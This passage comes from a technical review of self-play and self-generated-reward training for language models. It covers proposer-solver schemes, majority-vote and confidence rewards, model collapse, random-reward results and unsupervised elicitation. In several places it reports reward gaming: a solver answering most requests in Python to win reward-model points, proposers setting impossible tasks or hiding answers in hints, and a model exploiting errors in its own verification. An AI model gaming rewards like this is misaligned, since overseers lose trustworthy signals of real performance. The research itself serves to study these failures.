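proposer: 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

There are also penalties for badly formatted output. The proposer's reward is 0.25 if the solver succeeds in six of eight attempts, 0.875 if it succeeds in one, and 0 if it succeeds in none. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. Impossible tasks earn nothing unless a lucky guess makes them look solvable.

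The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model pretrained with extra code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. Although every training task was about code, the mathematics score rose more (from 23.9 to 39.1) than the coding score (from 56.6 to 61.6).

Some of this gain probably came from ability that the base model already had but did not show on the tests. Alibaba's post-training had raised the general version of the 7-billion-parameter model from 39.8 to 46.7. Results also depended heavily on the starting model. The average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and by about 13 for a 14-billion-parameter one. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose by 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 from training on human-selected problems. The Llama model also produced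 some alarming reasoning.

### Does Absolute Zero go beyond its base model?

A model can score higher on one attempt because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably finds solutions it could already produce. Making already likely answers more likely is called sharpening. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried to distinguish sharpening from learning to solve new problems using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

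Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0.1%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 30%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 93% to 55%. The trained model is more useful in practice, yet it has almost lost the ability to solve the second problem.

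Chae and colleagues compared models trained with Absolute Zero to their 3- and 7-billion-parameter base models on coding and competition mathematics. As expected from sharpening, the trained models did better with few attempts and the base models did better with many, though the difference with many attempts was not statistically significant. The experiments showed no sign of new abilities and no clear loss of existing ones.

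The paper also argues formally that self-play cannot produce solutions to which the base model gives zero probability. In practice, a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the limit is how many attempts can be made during training.

AlphaZero also learned only from moves it tried, but it progressed from random to superhuman play. It had few moves to choose from, and each improvement changed which moves it tried next. Language models might accumulate improvements in the same way over much longer training. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model was still improving on the kinds of task it practised after 200 training steps, so the comparison with its base model doesn't show where longer training would lead.

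### A majority vote

Without a program to check answers, training can treat the solver's most common answer as correct. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train models on mathematics questions that the models generated. It started with two copies of a base model and trained one as the proposer and the other as the solver, in alternation.

The solver answers each new question ten times. If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer's reward is

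1 − 2|p − ½| − (share of the batch made up of similar questions)

with a minimum of zero. The first part is highest when half the answers agree. The subtraction discourages the proposer from writing the same question again and again.

Suppose the proposer generates the question "How many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both?" In ten attempts, the solver gives the answer 40 six times, 46 three times and 52 once. Here p is 0.6, so the first part of the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the question belongs to a group of five similar ones in a batch of 100, a penalty of 0.05 reduces the proposer's reward to 0.75.

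To build a training set for the solver, the proposer writes 8,000 questions and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. This question qualifies, and its label is 40. The solver then trains on it, receiving a reward of 1 for each answer of 40 and 0 for any other answer.

In this case the majority is right. The answer 46 comes from forgetting to exclude numbers divisible by both. But if the solver had made that mistake six times and given the correct answer, 40, three times, the proposer would have received the same reward and 46 would have become the label. Training would then have penalised every correct answer. An ambiguous question can also bring the proposer a high reward, because the solver may split evenly between two readings.

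Huang and colleagues justify the target of one half with the variance of the solver's reward, p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that earn a reward. The variance is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%. A larger variance gives training more contrast between good and bad attempts. But when Chae and colleagues used the same target in Absolute Zero, accuracy on their validation tests fell by 2%. They concluded that other parts of R-Zero probably account for its success.

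After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score had risen 6.49 points, from 42.58 to 49.07. Its general reasoning score, an average that includes the mathematics score, had risen 7.54 points, from 27.10 to 34.64. Questions from a proposer with no special training raised the two scores to 44.36 and 30.83, so the trained proposer accounts for most of the gain in mathematics but only about half of the gain in general reasoning. Most of the improvement came in the first round.

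The labels became less reliable as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues checked the labels on samples of 200 questions against GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. By that standard, 79% of the labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. This kind of decline is one reason self-training can eventually collapse. R-Zero also worked as preparation for training on human-labelled mathematics problems. A model that went through R-Zero first scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on those problems alone.

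*Agent0* (2025) uses a similar pair of roles but gives the solver tools. It rewards the proposer for proposing tasks on which the solver uses those tools often.

### A score from the model itself

Majority voting works only when answers are short enough to match exactly. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model to follow open-ended instructions, which can have many different good answers. One model plays both roles, and a separate reward model scores its answers.

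For each instruction q, the solver writes a group of answers, and V(q) is their average score. The solver learns from how much each answer beats this average. The proposer's basic reward is −V(q), so it gains exactly what the solver loses, as in chess and other zero-sum games. But the proposer can win with instructions that nobody could follow well. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model discourages complete gibberish.

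In some experiments the game still degenerated. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not the user wanted any. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second score, from a frozen copy of the original model. It awards up to seven points for qualities such as a clear instruction and a complete, well-organised answer. If Q(q) is the average of these scores, the rewards become

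solver: reward model's score + quality score

proposer: −V(q) + Q(q)

Both roles now gain from a sensible exchange, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The researchers reported that training could then continue effectively indefinitely.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using GPT-4o to compare the trained model's answers with those of the original model. A model compared with an identical copy would win a third of the time, because ties count separately. Self-play raised the win rate to 40.6%, and reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions raised it to 40.9%. Applying self-play after that reinforcement learning raised the rate to 43.1%, but results got worse on a set of typical chatbot requests. A later abstract for the paper also reports improvements in mathematics and coding.

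The proposer's examples show why difficulty alone is a poor target. After 500 rounds, it generated a request to compare Montessori and traditional classrooms. The request after 1,000 rounds was for instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a scuba tank, and the one after 1,500 was for a working programming language, with a compiler, in under 1,000 characters. The solver's answers described the last two tasks as nearly impossible but still gave plausible-looking designs. A reward model could score such an answer above an honest refusal.

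"Data-free" here means that the researchers supplied no instructions for self-play. The reward model was still trained on curated preference data, and which one they used mattered a great deal. When they used an older reward model, the scores it gave rose during training, but performance on the final test did not improve.

### Writing whole environments

By 2026, researchers wanted models to practise tasks with many steps, such as using software tools to change a customer's booking. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have the same model write complete practice environments as Python programs and then act in them. Each program sets up a situation, responds to the model's actions and checks whether the model has succeeded.

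The proposer also writes a hint for each environment. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the difference in average reward shows whether there is something useful to learn.

| Average reward without the hint | With the hint | Difference | Likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Within reach |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Already mastered |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | Impossible or far too hard |

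The first row comes from one of SPADE's audio tasks, and the others are invented for comparison. A nonsensical environment scores zero on this measure because no hint can help. A proposer could still exploit the measure by leaving essential information out of the task and putting it in the hint. Liu and colleagues instruct the proposer not to reveal the answer. They also base 60% of its final reward on whether the solver's win rate is close to the 40–60% range, and only 40% on the effect of the hint.

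The comparison was with RLVE, a set of 400 hand-built environments. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and puzzles.

| Starting model | Before training | Hand-built environments | SPADE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 38.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 49.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE's advantage was largest for the biggest model, partly because the hand-built environments made that model worse on four of the eight tests. SPADE's gains were mostly on puzzles similar to the games it generated, while competition mathematics improved by only about one point. A separate version for tool use raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score on ACEBench-Agent, which tests multi-step work with simulated tools, from 62.0 to 75.9.

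Liu and colleagues argue that a model writing tasks from its own knowledge alone soon runs out of new ideas. They therefore gave the proposer passages from human documents. For the games, they drew on 15,000 documents, including web pages and science textbooks. They measured diversity by estimating the number of different items in a collection as a share of its size. The environments scored 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them, which means that 100 environments written without the documents were about as varied as four entirely different ones.

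### Starting from nothing

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) also does without a pretrained model. Two networks, a generator and a learner, start with random settings. The generator writes programs in a minimal language whose commands move along a tape, change the values on it, repeat steps, and read or output data. Every string of commands is a valid program, so even random strings run. The learner trains by ordinary next-token prediction on the programs' output rather than on text written by people.

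The generator needs a reward for useful programs. The researchers first considered rewarding output that was hard for the learner to predict, but random noise is the hardest output to predict and teaches nothing. Their final reward compares two directions in which the learner's settings can move.

reward = |g · d|

Here g is the direction in which the new output would push the learner, and d is the direction the learner has moved since the halfway point of its training so far, adjusted for how fast each setting normally changes. Output that the learner has mastered barely pushes it, so g is close to zero and the product is small. Noise pushes it in directions unrelated to its earlier progress, so the product is again small. The reward is large when new output requires more learning of a kind that has already proved possible.

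The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA without training it on any of them. Its prediction loss fell as computation C increased, following the formula

L(C) = E + A C^(−α)

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation and α sets the rate of improvement. With α at 0.1, for example, ten times as much computation would remove about a fifth of the loss above E. On most kinds of data, the measured rates were comparable to those from training directly on natural data. A similar rate does not mean equally good predictions, because the two kinds of training can have different values of A and E. Random programs from a fixed source led to much slower improvement, so the generator's training made a real difference.

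This is the closest language-model counterpart to AlphaZero. Both start with random networks, and both have a definite way to settle results: running a program determines the correct answer, just as the rules of chess determine the outcome of a game. The learner can pick up patterns common to many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting. But practice on abstract programs cannot teach it facts about the world, such as that Paris is the capital of France or that people usually dislike being deceived.

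### What "zero data" leaves in place

| Method | Starting model | What people chose or supplied for the tasks | Source of the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | Random network | Rules of the game | Rules of the game |
| SPIN | Model trained on demonstrations | Prompts and answers | The same answers |
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained model | Three task types and one seed program | Running code |
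| R-Zero | Pretrained model | Mathematics only, and limits on agreement | Majority vote |
| Language Self-Play | Post-trained model | Instructions for the proposer | Reward model and a seven-point rubric |
| SPADE | Post-trained model | Skills or tool-use format, and 15,000 documents per setting | Code written by the model, plus hints |
| Self-play pretraining | Two random networks | A programming language | Program output and the learner's progress |

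In most of these methods, the largest human contribution is the pretrained model. "Zero data" means that people supplied no new training problems, but the model had already learned from a large amount of human writing, including mathematics and code. Before self-play training with Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder scored 3.6 points below the general version of the same model in mathematics, and afterwards it scored 0.7 points higher. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that skill in coding helps a model benefit from the method. If they are right, the results depend partly on the mixture of text used in pretraining.

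People also choose the types of task. Absolute Zero excludes programs with random behaviour because their outputs would be hard to check. R-Zero uses mathematics because mathematical answers are easy to compare. Liu and colleagues chose six skills for SPADE's games, such as spatial reasoning and logical deduction. A proposer can write thousands of new tasks, but only within limits that reflect human judgement about what is worth practising.

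The checker also depends on human work. Python's developers decided what every command does, and researchers decided which programs were safe enough to run. Absolute Zero can check whether a program returns the second smallest number in a list, but not whether the program is useful to anyone.

Prompts contain further guidance. Language Self-Play prompts the proposer to stress-test the solver and not to request anything a language model cannot do. Its scoring prompt defines a good answer in seven lines. SPADE's prompts specify what a hint may reveal.

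Even self-play pretraining depends on human choices informed by natural data. Cowsik and colleagues tried several rewards at a small scale before choosing one. They also tuned settings such as the learning rate by checking how well the model predicted web text and DNA, which they acknowledge let a little information about natural data into the process. Researchers in the other experiments also measured success with tests that people had written or selected.

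Of the methods that began with language models, only SPIN and Language Self-Play trained directly on the quality of open-ended answers, and both relied on existing answers or preferences. Huang and colleagues regard creative writing and dialogue as a significant hurdle for R-Zero, because a majority vote works only for answers that are objectively right or wrong.

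## Why does training on self-generated rewards improve a model and then ruin it?

R-Zero's majority vote is an intrinsic reward, one that comes from the model itself. Training on such a reward can at first raise a model's scores about as fast as training on correct answers does. If training continues long enough, the scores usually fall, sometimes to almost zero, while the reward keeps rising.

### Confidence and agreement

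Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded a model for confidence alone. Their measure, self-certainty, is zero when the model treats every token in its vocabulary as equally likely to come next, and it grows as the predictions become more lopsided. For an answer of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens,

self-certainty = −(1/(T × V)) Σ log(V × p)

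where p is the probability the model gives to a token, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary at every position in the answer. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If one has a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, self-certainty at that position is 0.90. With 0.97 and 0.01 each, it is 2.08. The correct answer to the question appears nowhere in the formula.

Qwen2.5-3B wrote seven answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and training raised the probability of those with above-average self-certainty. The results were close to those from training on correct answers, and better on coding.

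| Reward used in training | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on the school problems. The untrained model tended to produce repetitive gibberish, and training mostly had to stop that, since the model cannot have learned school mathematics from a measure of its own confidence.

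The table's third row shows the other kind of intrinsic reward, agreement. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct.

r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model trains on the test questions without their answers. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, TTRL did nearly as well as training on the true answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's score fell slightly.

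At the start of training on the AIME, the vote produced the correct label only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the correct answer is 20, and in ten attempts the model gives 12 three times, 20 once, and six other answers once each. The vote picks 12 as the label. The six other answers correctly get a reward of 0, so six of the ten rewards are right even though the label is wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and say it explains much of the method's success. It can't be the whole explanation, because the only answer that training makes more likely in this example is a wrong one.

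Their results by difficulty suggest another explanation. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of five levels of MATH-500 and 22.3% on the hardest, an oddly small gap if weak mathematics was holding it back. After training, it scored 71.2% and 39.2%, and its answers to the easiest problems were about a quarter as long. Much of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer properly, a habit that carries over to other questions even when the label is wrong.

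### How the favourite answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what these rewards do to a model over many updates. The training they analyse maximises the average reward minus β times the policy's drift from its previous version. The policy that does this best has a known form:

π_new(y) = π_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With majority voting, r is 1 for the favourite answer and 0 for every other. If the favourite has probability p, its new probability is

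p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full update multiplies the favourite's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 0.5, that factor is e², or 7.39. A favourite that starts at a probability of 0.50 has odds of 1 to 1. After one update the odds are 7.39 to 1, a probability of 0.88, and after two they are 54.6 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

This is sharpening, and it works the same way whether the model's most common answer is right or wrong. If a model gives the correct answer in half of its attempts and its wrong answers are scattered, sharpening raises its score from 50% to nearly 100%, which accounts for a good part of the early gains. But if the most common answer is wrong and the correct one starts at a probability of 0.30, the same two updates reduce that probability to 0.07 and then 0.01. After that, even a switch to true rewards would have few correct attempts to reinforce.

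Real training steps move only part of the way to the ideal policy. He et al. prove that the favourite's probability still approaches 1, provided that the favourite never changes and every update raises its probability. The proof also assumes that drift is measured from the previous version of the model. Penalising drift from the original model would stop the probability at 0.88. However, training runs often set the penalty's strength, β, at 0.01 or lower, where the stopping point is also practically 1.

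Confidence rewards have a similar effect because the outputs that score well are mostly ones the model already considers likely. He and colleagues extend their analysis to these rewards.

### The rise and the fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the model's answers became more consistent with each other while its test scores fell.

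A comparison of five intrinsic rewards found that they failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. At 0.9 per token, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer 0.00003. Two rewards based on average uncertainty per token instead led the model to pad its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict.

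He et al. also tuned four settings, including the batch size and the number of answers per question. With nearly every combination, the model eventually got worse. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

Sharpening alone does not explain such a large fall in accuracy. If the most common answer to each question had stayed the same, accuracy would have settled at the level of the original majority vote, which is usually better than a single attempt. But in the worst runs almost none of the rewards were still right, so the most common answers must have changed. A likely reason is that one network answers all the questions. It can produce consistent answers to every question by learning a pattern that has little to do with any of them, such as always ending in the same way, and this earns as much reward as answering correctly.

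Experiments on single problems support the idea that training on one question affects a model's answers to others. He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, it only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed. Yet training on problems where the model was mostly wrong led it to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. On those two, its most confident answers were usually correct, so favoring those answers more strongly helped.

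### What decides when a model collapses

When a model collapses depends heavily on how often its confident answers were right at the start. On the same 17,000 problems, nearly all the rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B were wrong by step 200. For a model of the same size and family that had already been trained to reason, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout. Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, failed by step 40.

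He et al. used this to predict how well a model would respond to ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained models on majority votes and recorded the Model Collapse Step, the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps. The models that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on correct answers. Testing all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

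Seven models from three families are a small sample, especially if the families differ in other ways. As defined, the measure also requires correct answers, although He and colleagues say it doesn't. They define a correct reward as one that matches the reward a correct answer would have given, so the measure could save a developer computation but not labels.

The model remained stable for all 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 were the same in three separate runs. After training on 32 problems, the model had drifted half as far from the original as after training on 512. He and colleagues suggest that the model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. This may be why TTRL works well on competition papers with a few dozen questions.

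They then picked 32 problems on which the majority vote was almost always wrong. Within 100 steps, every label was wrong, but the model's scores on two competition tests still went up.

### Random rewards and single examples

An earlier result makes that one less surprising. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, unrelated to its answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

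A random reward should have no effect on average because it doesn't depend on the model's output. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged for the same reason. The gains must therefore come from some other feature of the training, from chance, or from the test.

Contamination is one possible explanation. If a model has seen a test during pretraining, training may only have to bring out answers it has memorised. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. One study in the review found that, on problems the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that spurious rewards activate memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that Qwen's official chat format made the untrained model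 do much worse. Its starting score was therefore probably too low, and part of the gain may just be the model adapting to an unfamiliar format.

Another explanation involves clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of an output. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping favours outputs that are already likely, in which case random rewards would also cause sharpening. Other researchers calculated that this effect is too small to matter and attributed the gains to the strength of the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and settings.

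However, memorised tests don't fully explain the gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised. They took two versions of OLMo-2, saved shortly before and shortly after its developers switched to more carefully chosen pretraining text, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. In one comparison, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5.

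The later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but it was one of 16 runs, and nobody could have identified it as the best without knowing the correct answers. The average gain is a better guide to what someone without labels can expect from random rewards.

In a related experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. Some runs still improved greatly if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, but none improved with random tokens alone. The instruction evidently brings out a way of working that the model already has, which a lucky series of rewards can then strengthen.

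Experiments with a single training example support the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reported substantial gains in mathematics from training on one problem. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved answers in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem designed to combine several subjects worked better still. Unlike the experiments with random rewards, these used a correct answer. But one problem contains almost no chemistry, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

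Early gains are therefore weak evidence for any particular reward. If random rewards can raise a model's score on a popular test, a higher score after rewarding confidence does not show that confidence is a good measure of correctness. A fair trial needs a random-reward control, several families of models, and problems written after the models were trained.

### When the model also writes the questions

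In proposer-solver systems such as R-Zero and Absolute Zero, the training questions can deteriorate as well as the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked whether good rewards or good questions matter more. They trained a solver based on Qwen3-4B-Base to predict what short Python programs would print. A filter like Absolute Zero's admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output on two runs. They rewarded the solver either for predicting the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts.

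They repeated the experiment in a small programming language with 15 operations, in which every valid program has exactly one output. The table gives the solver's accuracy after training. Before training, its accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language.

| Proposer judges difficulty by | Solver's reward | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Small language, filter on | Small language, filter off |
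| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| True output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Its own answer | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

Without the filter, training in Python failed even with true rewards. The proposer got a higher reward when the solver failed, and it began to write programs whose output was impossible to learn to predict because it varied from run to run. For example, Python does not always print the members of a set in the same order. When the reward was based on agreement, the solver's attempts became unanimous and almost entirely wrong within about 200 steps.

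Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter is sufficient for stability and that no reward is sufficient without it. The small language complicates the second conclusion, because solvers trained there on true outputs did not collapse without the filter, though they didn't improve either. Stability seems to depend on the questions having definite answers, whether a filter or the language itself guarantees this.

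The first half depends on how long training lasts. These runs stopped after at most 700 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable run on majority votes lasted about 1,000 before collapsing. The models and tasks differ, so the step counts are not directly comparable, but a longer run with the filter would be a useful test. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were entering the training set, so the solver was mostly practising on old ones.

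When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the filter was off, a proposer that knew the true outputs sped up the collapse. The researchers call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the proposer writing clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts quickly converge, whether right or wrong.

Pu and colleagues also let a share of the bad programs through the filter.

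| Bad programs admitted | Accuracy at predicting outputs | Average over a mixed set of tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 67% | 62% |
| 20% | 65% | above its starting level |
| 40% | 0.4% | 33% (started at 31%) |
| 70% | – | 31% (started at 32%) |

At 40%, the solver had lost the skill it was practising, but the mixed average had risen slightly, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the collapse. Anyone with the true outputs could have seen a warning earlier. With only 5% of bad programs admitted, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training questions had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44.

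### Questions that only look new

A valid question can still be useless for training if it repeats an earlier one. R-Zero penalizes similar questions, but it compares only their wording, and only within one batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this penalty fell during training while repetition rose. The proposer was reusing questions from earlier rounds, with a new story around the same calculation. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits needs the same two equations as one about vehicles and their wheels.

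Their remedy is to store the questions from all earlier rounds and penalise new ones that resemble them. A separate coding model translates each question into a short program, and another model compares the programs, so a question about chickens and one about cars count as similar if their programs do. R-Zero's gains usually stop or reverse after three rounds, but Qwen3-4B-Base kept improving for five with this method. Its mathematics score reached 52.6, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. The solver's labels were still majority votes, so more varied questions did nothing to correct a mistake shared by most of its answers.

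In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer, on proofs in Lean. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove. For each theorem the model hadn't yet proved, a second copy of it, the proposer, wrote a simpler, related theorem for practice. A third copy, the Guide, scored each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward was the Guide's score multiplied by a score for difficulty.

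Without the Guide, more than 80% of the practice theorems came to have conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. The practice theorems then gave the solver more to train on but taught it less. From the learning curves, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the model would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point difference is modest, given that they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Showing the proposer the unproved theorems mattered more. When the researchers removed both this and the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

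Lean checks every proof, so the solver in these experiments never trains on a false reward. Sharpening could still stop progress. With one common training algorithm, the solver became so predictable that it either always proved a theorem or never did. The proposer then had nothing left to learn from, because it earns no reward for either kind of theorem. A different algorithm avoided this problem by training only on proofs of theorems that the solver proved at most half the time.

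### A little human data

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to stabilize R-Zero with a small number of existing questions and answers, taken from a collection of 232,000 gathered from the web. The proposer sees up to five of them as examples when it writes a question, and the solver trains on both the existing questions and the new ones. The scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

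| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Self-play with 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| Self-play with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| All the human data, no self-play | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model did as well with about 11,600 human examples plus self-play as with all 232,000 examples and no self-play. The smaller model still did clearly worse with the reduced set. Including human examples in the prompt also kept the length and variety of the generated questions roughly constant. R-Zero's questions became much less varied within 50 steps and then very long, since length makes a question look both different and difficult.

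It is less certain that the examples raised the scores by steadying self-play. Yu and colleagues do not report results for a model trained on the 1% or 5% alone, and the experiments with single examples suggest such a model might do quite well. Yu and colleagues also cite SPICE, a system whose proposer writes questions about documents and takes the answers from the text. It scored 51.4 and 55.4, about as well as the versions with human examples, so ordinary human writing may be enough to steady self-play when it contains the answers.

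### Which remedies bring in outside information?

Many proposed fixes for majority voting use only the model's own outputs. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) lists several, such as giving less weight to narrow majorities and penalising low-confidence answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error to explain what these fixes can and cannot repair.

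Suppose a model gives the correct answer 55% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. A majority vote among nine attempts will pick the wrong answer 38% of the time, purely by chance. With 101 attempts, that falls to about 16%. More samples or more cautious updates can deal with this kind of error. But if the model gives the wrong answer 55% of the time, more votes make that answer more likely to be chosen as the label. In general, you can't tell from the votes which situation the model is in.

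| Remedy | What comes from outside the model | Can it correct a wrong answer that the model prefers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More votes, or weighted votes | Nothing | No |
| Few training problems | Nothing | No, but it limits the damage |
| Penalties for repeated questions (R-Diverse) | Other models' view of which questions are alike | No |
| Filtering programs by running them | Whether a program has a definite output | No, unless the output is also used as the label |
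| The Guide, with Lean | Human theorems, a rubric and a proof checker | Yes, through Lean |
| Human examples | Questions and correct answers | Yes, on those questions |

The Guide needed more outside help than its name suggests. Bailey and colleagues wrote its rubric by reading practice theorems during a long trial run, looking for flaws and instructing the Guide to give theorems with those flaws lower scores. They also had to fine-tune it on 2,048 examples from an OpenAI model before it reliably gave scores in the right format.

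Self-verification is harder to classify. In this method, the model writes an answer and then judges, in a separate step, whether it is correct. He et al. tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 46 from 3, 7 and 25 takes some searching, but checking that 3 × 7 + 25 = 46 is easy. Two small Qwen models did much better with this reward than with one based on confidence. Around step 200, the model began to exploit mistakes in its own judgments, and the share of correct rewards dropped. That share then recovered and stayed above half, while the true success rate kept rising.

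He et al. group self-verification with external rewards and see it as a way past the limits of intrinsic ones. Their results show that a model can learn from itself when it is better at checking answers than at finding them. But the model is still checking its own work, and its reliability depended on how the prompt was worded. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with one prompt and failed with another, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. The experiment also used Countdown, a puzzle that a few lines of code can check perfectly, so it doesn't show whether self-verification would work on a task such as reviewing a research plan, where the model may be no better at spotting a flaw than at avoiding one.

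## Can a model's knowledge be drawn out with no labels at all?

A majority vote treats each question separately, so it can't correct a wrong answer that the model usually gives. But the answer to one question can also be evidence about the answers to others. If a model has learned what makes a statement true or a reply helpful, labels that follow this concept should be consistent with one another across thousands of examples.

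Unsupervised elicitation means getting a model to apply a concept it already has, without using any labels. Researchers hope that pretraining has already taught the model what truth and helpfulness are, so that further training only has to identify the right concept. This would matter most for work that people are bad at judging.

### Looking for truth inside the network

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method of this kind, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS uses the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text, and ignores the model's output.

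For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one version answered "yes" and one answered "no", and record the model's activations for each. They subtract the average "yes" activations from those of every "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the word itself no longer distinguishes the two. They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the answer is true.

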